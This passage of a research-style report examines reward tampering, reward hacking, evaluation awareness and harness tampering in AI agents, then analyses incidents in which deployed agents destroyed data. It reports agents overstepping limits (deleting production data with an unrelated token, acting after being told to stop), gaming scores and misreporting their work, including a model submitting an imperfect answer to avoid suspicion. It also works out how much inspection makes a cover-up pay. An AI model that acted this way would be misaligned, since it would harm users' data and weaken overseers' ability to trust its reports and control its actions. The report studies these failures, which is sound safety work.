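Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its advice. The last row of their table supports this, since hindsight still helped when the chatbot's own model ran the simulation. But a model can check whether a television has 8K resolution by looking at its listed features. To simulate the storeroom, it would need to know what the room contains and how heat affects those contents. Their reply also concerns persuasion, and an agent that persuades nobody can still learn to take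 actions that the simulator wrongly rates as successful.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, observed this in WebShop, a test environment that imitates an online shop. They trained an agent in a simulator, a language model that predicted the shop's pages and outcomes, and then replayed the agent's actions in the actual shop program. After 30 rounds of training, 37 of 1,024 runs were false successes, in which the simulator accepted a purchase that failed in the shop. After 75 rounds, there were 131. False failures, the reverse error, stayed between 8 and 12. Some of the increase in false successes could have come from the agent getting better at shopping, since more successes leave more room for false ones, but its real success rate rose only from 29.5 to 48.5 percent between rounds 30 and 60. Training seems to have steered the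 agent towards purchases that the simulator wrongly accepted.

Some contact with the real outcome reduced the harm. Mao and colleagues trained the agent for 75 more rounds after its first 75, correcting the simulator's verdicts in a random half of the task groups. The agent then succeeded on 60.5 percent of 200 test tasks when they corrected only false successes, 52.5 percent when they corrected only false failures, and 45 percent when they corrected nothing. Correcting both gave 55 percent, surprisingly less than correcting only false successes, but gaps of a few points mean little with 200 tasks. In another comparison, replacing every simulated reward with the real one for 30 rounds led to 60 percent success instead of 51, although the agent still saw simulated pages.

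Simulated feedback can still be useful. The best agent, at 68.5 percent, started with 30 rounds in the shop program and then used a random mixture of real and simulated feedback. An agent trained only in the shop program reached 63.5 percent. Simulators can also mistake success for failure. In recorded runs of ALFWorld, the household game, false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45.

### Tests on language-model agents

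Recent training experiments support the theory only in part. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models only for task performance. In a question-answering task, this training taught the agents to use a forbidden tool, a shortcut that the reward did not penalize, and use of the tool rose from under 1 percent to almost 100 percent. However, the agents passed off the forbidden source as ordinary search in only 5 to 15 percent of cases. In a separate role-playing test, deception rose for one model and fell for the other two.

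*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training customer-service agents with rewards that favoured the company did not make them lie more often, beyond chance variation. The company in the test would save money by denying customers what they are owed. The test first confirms that the model knows what the customer is owed, so a false denial can't be an honest mistake. Training directed at honesty made lies rarer. The training was small in scale, using a few open models and a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The theorems describe the policy that training would reach with unlimited data, so a short run that stops earlier doesn't refute them. It does show that rewarding an agent for the company's preferred outcome doesn't always quickly teach it to lie.

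None of these experiments measured the evaluator's beliefs, so they can't test thresholds like the 83 percent in the CUDA example. They also didn't look for overjustification.

Developers increasingly use language models to score agents. Advani tested such judges on failed runs, some ending with an honest admission of failure and others with a false claim of success. In all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the judges tended to rate the honest failures as worse. Given one run of each kind, they would pick the honest one as the clearer failure roughly 70 to 82 percent of the time. Advani didn't train agents on these scores, but an agent trained on them would get more reward for the false claim.

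*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that current agents may overstate what they have done because training penalises them for admitting that their work is incomplete. This would happen if evaluators rated reports with such admissions below reports of complete work. The paper doesn't test this explanation by training a model.

It also describes how the problem could arise even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always does the work it reports, the reward is the same whether it is given for doing the work or for claiming to have done it. For example, an agent might train on a simulated pump that never blocks and report "dose delivered" after every command. Each report would be true and earn full marks, so the agent would have no reason to learn to check a flow meter before making the same report about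 a real pump.

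## When does an agent gain by changing the report instead of the world?

An agent that reports "dose delivered" after every command has no reason to interfere with the reporting or scoring while its pump never blocks. Once the pump blocks, the agent could still keep its score by altering the reading, the log or the program that scores it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this *reward tampering* in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward, weakening or breaking the link between the two rewards.

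Tampering can change the program that calculates the reward, or the information that program receives. In one of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent gets reward for each diamond that its camera shows in a goal area. If the agent tapes small pictures of diamonds to the lens, the program gives it reward even though no diamond has moved.

Other behaviours can give an agent more reward than it should get. Suppose a pump should feed a reactor at 40 ml a minute, but worn tubing limits it to 34.

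| Behaviour | With the pump | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a badly chosen goal | The agent sends 40 ml a minute down a waste line, because the reward depends only on flow | Accurate |
| Hiding an error | The agent leaves a stall out of its report | Incomplete |
| Honest mistake | The agent enters a wrong calibration figure, and the reading happens to rise to 40 | False |
| Reward tampering | The agent changes the calibration figure because this brings the reading to 40 | False |

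Hiding errors, which leads to the deceptive inflation described earlier, can become tampering. Under Everitt and colleagues' test, it does so when the agent changes the link between the world and the record more than the designer intended. Turning off a log that the user requires is therefore tampering, while changing log settings that the agent is allowed to choose is not.

Tampering and honest mistakes can leave identical records. A mistake doesn't depend on the score and could just as easily have lowered it, but an agent that tampers for the reward would have no reason to do so if tampering no longer increased the reward.

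### Four points of access

The measured outcome and the true outcome can part at four points:

- The **sensor** responds to whatever is in front of it, and an agent that aims a camera or picks a sampling point decides what that is.
- The **calibration** turns the sensor's signal into a reading. An agent that looks after its own equipment has to adjust it as the tubing wears.
- The **log** records the readings. Agents often write part of it themselves, including the final summary.
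- The **scoring program** turns the record into a reward. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, the agent can edit the files that test its code.

Tool-using agents often have write access to at least one of these points because their work requires it. For example, an agent that is allowed to calibrate a meter can also miscalibrate it. An agent with a general command line may be able to change a log as easily as any other file, unless the log is stored where the agent can't modify it.

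Gabor and colleagues count two kinds of cheating. An agent can write the expected answers into its program, which exploits a weak test without changing it, or it can edit the test itself. Only editing the test is tampering as Everitt and colleagues use the term. Most published figures combine the two kinds under the name *reward hacking*.

### How much inspection is enough?

Whether tampering pays depends on the chance of being caught. In an invented example, doing a task costs 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.7, and success pays 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. Altering the report costs 0.05. It pays 1 if nobody notices and loses 1 if someone catches it, which happens with probability q. It is therefore worth

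(1 − q) − q − 0.05 = 0.95 − 2q

This is more than 0.5 when q is below 0.225.

An inspector catches the agent only by inspecting the run and finding the alteration. The chance of catching it is therefore q = i × d, where i is the share of runs inspected and d is the chance that an inspection reveals the alteration. If the inspector reads only the altered log, d may be close to zero, and then even inspecting every run achieves almost nothing. With an independent flow meter that reveals 90 percent of alterations, inspecting more than one run in four makes tampering worth less to the agent than doing the task.

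That result applies to an agent that chooses once, at the start. An agent could also attempt the task and alter the report only if the attempt fails. An honest report of failure earns no reward, so the agent then gains by altering the report whenever 0.95 − 2q is above zero, which means whenever q is below 0.475.

| Chance of being caught, q | Attempt the task and report honestly | Attempt it, and alter the report after a failure | Alter the report at once |
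|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

Inspecting one run in four would stop an agent from skipping the work but not from covering up a failure. Preventing cover-ups with the same flow meter would require inspecting about 53 percent of runs. To cover up a failure, the agent also has to know that it failed. If it receives "OK" from a blocked pump, it will make a false report even though it has no reason to tamper.

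Inspections must also be hard to predict. If the agent can tell which runs someone will inspect, q is zero for all the others, whatever its average across runs. An agent can also lower d. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card describing a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test. The model deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

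Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which tampering would gain the agent nothing, even without inspection. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so a plan to rewrite the function earns no extra reward. But some agents built this way would also resist corrections from their users, because a correction changes the function too. Another design rewards the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. Taping pictures to the lens would then gain it nothing, since it knows where the diamonds are. The second design requires a way to read the agent's beliefs. It also requires observations that reveal whether the task is done, which a pump that only counts motor turns doesn't provide.

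### Dispositions acquired in training

The calculation assumes that the agent weighs q before every action. A language model's behaviour also depends on dispositions it acquired in training, so the model may tamper even when it is almost certain to be caught, or stay honest even when nobody could find out.

Højmark and colleagues tested one such disposition, a tendency to do whatever the model believes its *grader* (an automated evaluator) rewards. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

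A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 programming tests, the models also became more likely during training to side with the grader on neutral matters of coding style.

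This result is evidence about a motive for tampering rather than tampering itself, because a model can follow a grader's supposed preference without altering the grader's score. The versions tested had also not had the safety training that released models receive. But the result shows that the disposition to follow such preferences can grow as a by-product of training for ability. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, explicit training in cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

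### Interference without a conflict of aims

The calculation also assumes that the agent gains from a report that harms its user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant whose goals exactly match its user's would ever restrict what the user sees. It defines an action as *interfering with observations* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the user more information.

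"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that the best assistant sometimes has to interfere with what a person sees. In one example, a person wants to install CUDA and sees a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software but can't tell them. It can only remove entries from the list, so it should hide the versions that won't work so that the person picks one that will.

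A person who knows that the assistant filters the list this way learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution without interference if they judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. The assistant also never needs to hide anything if it can send messages freely. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

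An assistant may also disguise the options to learn what a person prefers, or simplify them for a person who makes mistakes. As an example of simplifying, suppose one of two command settings is better, by either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, and a short summary only names the better setting. The person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is its expected value, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, they choose between expected values of 4 and 0, and earn 3.93 points on average. With the manual, they earn 3.86, because they pick the worse setting 27 percent of the time when the difference is only 1.

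None of this is reward tampering, because the true outcome improves, so a missing log entry doesn't prove that the agent was working against its user. But an agent that shares its user's aims doesn't generally have reason to hide errors. In another CUDA example, the installation is equally likely to have worked or failed, and the person can run an experiment that earns 1 if it worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, they should decline and earn nothing. With one, they can run the experiment only if the installation worked and earn 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns the log on.

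### Detecting altered measurements

Researchers began building tests for altered measurements before language models commonly worked as agents. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. It presents four sets of text examples. In one, short programs may remove a diamond from a simulated vault, and three measurements check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and still pass all three checks.

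A detector has to distinguish these cases from those where the diamond is still there. It learns from simple examples, in which the measurements always match the truth, and from complicated ones, in which they may not match and no label shows whether they do. If only some of the three measurements indicate a diamond, something has probably interfered with them. One method therefore trains the detector to recognize such cases and then looks for similar signs where all three agree.

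Some methods beat simple baselines on three of the four sets. The baselines did better on the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests. For the diamonds, the paper says in its discussion that no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists four that did.

Roger and colleagues produced the false measurements themselves and didn't train any system to tamper. Two of their datasets also contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which they think makes those datasets considerably less realistic. Denison and colleagues (2024) then investigated tampering by language models themselves in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Højmark and colleagues cite that paper to support the idea that a reward-seeking model may eventually try to seize control of the reward process.

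### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents now have write access to their scoring by design. A self-improving agent edits its own harness, runs the new version on a set of tasks, scores it, and keeps the versions that do well. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for *harness tampering*, which they define as edits that make a version appear better than it is or that break other rules about permissions, sources or completeness. In their opening example, two lines among many harmless ones replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

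They audited published records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, a research agent that changes its workspace but not its harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These figures depend on the auditor, a language model called GPT-5.6 Luna. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of harmless edits made to look like tampering. If each clean iteration contained three such harmless edits, and the auditor judged each independently, it would flag about 18 percent of clean iterations, close to the whole rate for AFlow. It would take nearly 30 such edits per iteration to explain the rate for ADAS.

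The labels also don't distinguish edits by intent or by whether they raised the score. A bug that files a result under the wrong version counts the same as a forged accuracy figure, so the table doesn't show how often agents tampered with records deliberately to raise their score. The distinction may matter little to a user, since both edits leave a false record.

Some of these edits lasted. The final best versions contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some findings from the first ten iterations remained after 80 to 100. Selecting for high scores would tend to preserve edits that inflate the score, but Wang and colleagues don't test whether this is why the edits survived.

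### Rates for current models

The rates in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, are for reward hacking in general. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises the results from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The table shows how often each model cheated on tasks that were impossible to complete.

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
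|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

An agent can't gain by working honestly on an impossible task, as in the earlier calculation after a failure. The rates therefore measure behaviour when the incentive to cheat is strong, and they should be lower on ordinary work. Telling the model not to cheat reduced cheating by Mythos Preview on both kinds of task, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on computer tasks when given that instruction.

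In one outside test, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated, but some of their rivals cheated more than half the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which the safety company Gray Swan ran with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds rates of 4.1 percent each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The test counts tampering with the scorer together with other shortcuts. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using, which is a side effect, not a false report.

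### A general tendency or contrived tests?

Several results suggest that cheating occurs across different models and tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to raise their visible reward in simple grid worlds while a hidden safety score stayed flat or fell. It attributes this to capable models optimising an imperfect measure, rather than to particular training choices. InternetUA also describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, rather than alter a score.

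One objection is that researchers design many of these tests to make cheating easy and honest success impossible, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The variation between models is also evidence against the idea that agents inevitably cheat. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where shortcuts included tampering with scoring functions, rates ranged from zero to 13.9 percent across 13 models.

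An artificial test can also understate the problem if the model recognises it as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The drop is what the inspection calculation would predict for an agent that expects someone to check, although the model may also have taken the line as a hint about what its users wanted.

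Low rates in a system card are therefore hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

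The evidence supports the limited claim that many models will take a shortcut to a score when they have access and honest work is failing. How often they do so varies greatly with the model and the setting. There is less evidence of tampering in the strict sense, because few of the tests count it separately.

None of these works reports an AI agent tampering with a physical sensor. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, but the example is hypothetical. The tests took place in software, where such a case could not occur, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show that agents with instruments would behave better.

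Everitt and colleagues give a reason to expect an agent to tamper with other targets before a sensor it shares with its evaluator. Spoiling the sensor would also deprive the agent of readings it needs for its own work. For example, an agent that relies on a flow meter would control a pump poorly if it disturbed the meter, but it could change the log and still know the true flow.

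## What did deployed agents believe when they destroyed data?

When an agent destroys someone's data in ordinary use, researchers usually have only its commands, its messages and the owner's account, so they have to infer what it believed from what it did. For example, an agent that moves files into a folder acts as though the folder exists. In a test, researchers also know the true state of the system and can repeat the run.

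### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. Slashdot reports that he asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new one and moving the files there.

The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can rename the file to the folder's name. Each move therefore replaced the previously moved file, and the agent overwrote all the files but one, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*.

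Gupta discovered the problem when he looked for the new folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent admitted that it had lost the files. His post *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* (published as anuraag2601) quotes the agent's explanation that the folder command "likely failed silently" and that its moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The agent added that security restrictions stopped it from searching outside the project folder. Attempts to restore the files failed.

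The word "likely" shows that the agent was guessing, and its account leaves unclear whether the tool hid the error or the agent overlooked it. Either way, listing the folders before the first move would have revealed the problem. The report of the incident comes from Gupta alone, but he also published what he presents as the full session log, and the database's Japanese entry, *インシデント 1178*, links to it.

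### A rollback that worked

In the same month, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to stop making changes. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that the agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the data. The agent later wrote that it had broken a written instruction to make no more changes "without explicit permission".

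The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. Lemkin later reported that he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Hackaday made the same mistake as the agent, writing that Replit had no rollback features and that "everything was lost".

The agent's mistaken belief that the data was unrecoverable could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it and rebuilt from nothing, though it did not cause the deletion. This could have happened without any tool returning false feedback. The agent could have found that the rollback worked by trying it, as Lemkin did.

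### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's *production* database, the live one that customers relied on. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine task in *staging*, an environment for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one that PocketOS kept in an unrelated file for managing web addresses. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

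When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides agree on the command and the lack of an undo, but their accounts otherwise differ.

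| | Crane, the day after | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Every token had full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up steps didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | Railway also keeps off-site copies, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup | Railway recovered all the data |

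The last difference arises because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered anything. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he later confirmed the recovery. The row on backups shows that missing information affected people as well as the agent, since Railway's interface did not indicate that usable copies remained.

Press summaries added errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Anthropic only supplied the model. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but the 30 hours in Crane's post are the time since the deletion, during which Railway had not given an answer about recovery.

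Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But another customer had lost a volume in the same way eleven days before the incident. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation that said so. Only deletions made through the website's dashboard could be undone, and only within 48 hours. The agent could therefore have learned the consequences of its command before sending it.

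Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The change made recovery easier, but a pending deletion can now look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. The volumes were still within the 48-hour delay. An agent that checks its work by listing the volumes could make the same mistake.

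### A tool that emptied the live database

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The post is the only evidence for the case.

The developer was redesigning some pages and had connected the agent directly to the production database. The agent could run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself. It used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. To do this, Prisma needs a *shadow database*, which it empties and rebuilds from a list of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database to use as the shadow database.

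Prisma reset all 22 tables, removing users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated list of past changes didn't include them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Part of the content was restored from backups and other sources.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing that the address belonged to the live site but not knowing that Prisma would empty it. The name "migrate diff" could easily suggest that the command only compares things. In that case, the agent would have been wrong about P, the effect of its action, rather than *s*, the system it was connected to. The developer's post doesn't establish which mistake the agent made.

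### 614 folders that led elsewhere

Another Reddit post, since deleted, described a larger loss in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer working on software for analysing historical stock options asked Claude Code to test repairs on copies of the files without touching the originals. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy that the developer called the "mirror".

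The mirror contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the developer's working files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, attributes the loss to a clean-up script the agent had written, which did not recognise the links. The script followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. The agent acted as though everything inside the mirror was stored there.

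The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 belonged to the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer to stop and read its message. By then it had also damaged Git, the system that stores earlier versions of the project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer held the contents needed to restore those files.

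### A television series and a disputed agent

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to a summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the series. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

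TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the series again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027. Lindqvist's first statement denied that an agent had "acted independently", but *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this did not rule out AI altogether. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement.

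TV4 reached this finding itself, and a broadcaster may prefer not to embarrass a supplier. But the only evidence against the finding is anonymous, and nobody has published a log or a command, so the case can't be counted as an agent's mistake.

### Sorting the five remaining cases

An agent can destroy data because it is wrong about what an earlier action did, because it is wrong about which system it is connected to, or because it understands the situation but makes a poor decision. Most of these cases fit one cause better than the others, though PocketOS fits two.

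| Incident | What the agent seems to have believed | What was true | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | The command to create it had failed | False belief about an outcome |
| Replit | It was not allowed to make changes | The same | Poor judgement |
| PocketOS | The deletion would affect only staging | The volume held production data | False belief about the system, and poor judgement |
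| Prisma | The database was disposable, or the command harmless | Prisma would empty the live database | Probably a false belief about the system |
| The mirror | The folders belonged to the test copy | They led to live files | False belief about the system |

The Replit entry is based on the assumption that the agent still had the instruction in its context and considered it when it acted. At PocketOS, the agent would have shown poor judgement even if its guess had been right, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it used a token PocketOS had stored for a different purpose.

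The Gemini CLI case is the only one that clearly depended on feedback about an earlier action. At PocketOS and in the Prisma case, a single command did the damage, so even a perfect report afterwards would have come too late. Those agents needed to check what they were connected to and what the command would do before running it. That information also comes from observation, but it isn't consequence feedback because it concerns the situation before the action.

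Feedback might have limited the September loss. The script deleted an average of about 540 files a second, so it would have reached 7,300 deletions, the number it was supposed to make, in about 14 seconds. If it had counted its deletions and stopped there, it would have spared at least 40,000 of the 48,218 live files, regardless of the order in which it deleted files.

### How much do permissions and backups explain?

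*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, presents similar findings from a larger collection of 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed damage, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers attributed the problems to the model, its *framework* (roughly what this report calls the harness) or the user, and a report could have several causes.

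| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The framework's rules about access failed | 204 |
| The model took an action the user hadn't requested | 130 |
| The user had approved actions automatically or without real review | 80 |
| The model broke an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The user couldn't tell from the request what it would do | 31 |
| Nothing recorded or could reverse the changes | 22 |

Failures of access rules appear in 70 percent of the reports. The last two rows come closest to missing information about effects, and together they cover at most 53 reports, or 18 percent. However, the researchers conclude that agents and users generally have too little information about what commands do to files. In the 152 cases where they could establish the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong 68 percent of the time. Missing feedback may therefore explain agents' failure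 to notice damage more often than it explains the damage itself.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents would repair damage they could see. They built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it restore an earlier state. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of its task. Because the system also let agents undo changes, it's unclear from this result how much the information alone would have helped.

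Users often give agents wide permissions deliberately. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code's users can require it to ask before certain actions, but some prefer to let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. Narrower permissions would have stopped the PocketOS and Prisma deletions whatever the agents believed. Separate backups would not have prevented any of the errors, but they determine how much data can be recovered. Zhong and colleagues could judge whether the damage was reversible in 180 of the reports they collected, and in 40 percent of those, nobody could fully undo it.

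### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane presents the agent's explanation as a written confession and "the agent on the record". But the model retains nothing between turns, so when someone asks why it acted, it can only interpret the transcript. Another model could write a similar confession from the same transcript.

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, based on the user's log, that the deletion command ended in "~/", the symbol for the user's home directory. Claude referred to the agent that ran the command in the third person, as "the Claude Code instance". The diagnosis was useful because anyone could check it against the command, but Claude had inferred it from the log rather than remembering the event.

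An agent's confession is also weak evidence of its motive, for the same reason that the pump's "OK" was no evidence of flow. When an angry user asks why an agent broke its rules, the agent will probably list the rules and apologise. It could do so whether it had mistaken the volume for a staging volume, never considered the question, or known the truth and carried on. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about details the chatbot reported about itself.

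Agents' explanations can also contain errors. Gemini CLI wrote that the files were in an unknown location when it had overwritten most of them, and Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's developer forum, quotes an agent's explanation that a deletion command running for more than 16 minutes "went rogue". A command like that deletes whatever its instructions cover, so the phrase doesn't explain what went wrong. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on the same forum, another agent expressed "infinite shame, regret, and guilt" after wiping a drive. The useful part of its message was the faulty command, which a reader could examine.

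What an agent wrote before the damage and which checks it ran or skipped are better evidence of its beliefs than its later explanation. If the PocketOS agent had written "this is the staging volume" before deleting it, that would support its later explanation. Even then, the written reasoning might leave out something that influenced the choice.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The number of public reports depends on more than how often agents fail:

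reports = tasks × share that cause damage × share of those that someone reports

Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot, but they can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing how much people use each one and how readily they report damage. Suppose people report a tenth of the cases in which an agent causes damage. Then 100 reports could come from a million tasks if one in a thousand causes damage, or from 100 million tasks if one in 100,000 does.

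Users are also more likely to report dramatic failures publicly. If an agent notices its mistake and restores the file at once, the user has little reason to write about it. In these reports, 68 percent of agents carried on unaware, but the share is probably lower among all agents that damage files. Most of the reports, 205 of 290, came from GitHub issues, where programmers are more likely to post than other users.

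Entries in incident databases also don't always correspond to single events. The AI Incident Database may file a similar later event as a variant of an earlier one. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's lost files with a separate security flaw that could have let attackers steal data, and its AI-generated summary presents them as parts of one story.

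### Losses outside the computer

The losses in these cases were digital, but some had effects offline. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

None of the accounts describes an injury or a broken machine, but Zhong and colleagues studied only files, so their collection could not show how often agents cause physical damage. The clearest documented case so far occurred in testing rather than everyday use. Researchers stopped trials with real robotic arms after GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware.

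## What happens when people act and observe on the agent's behalf?

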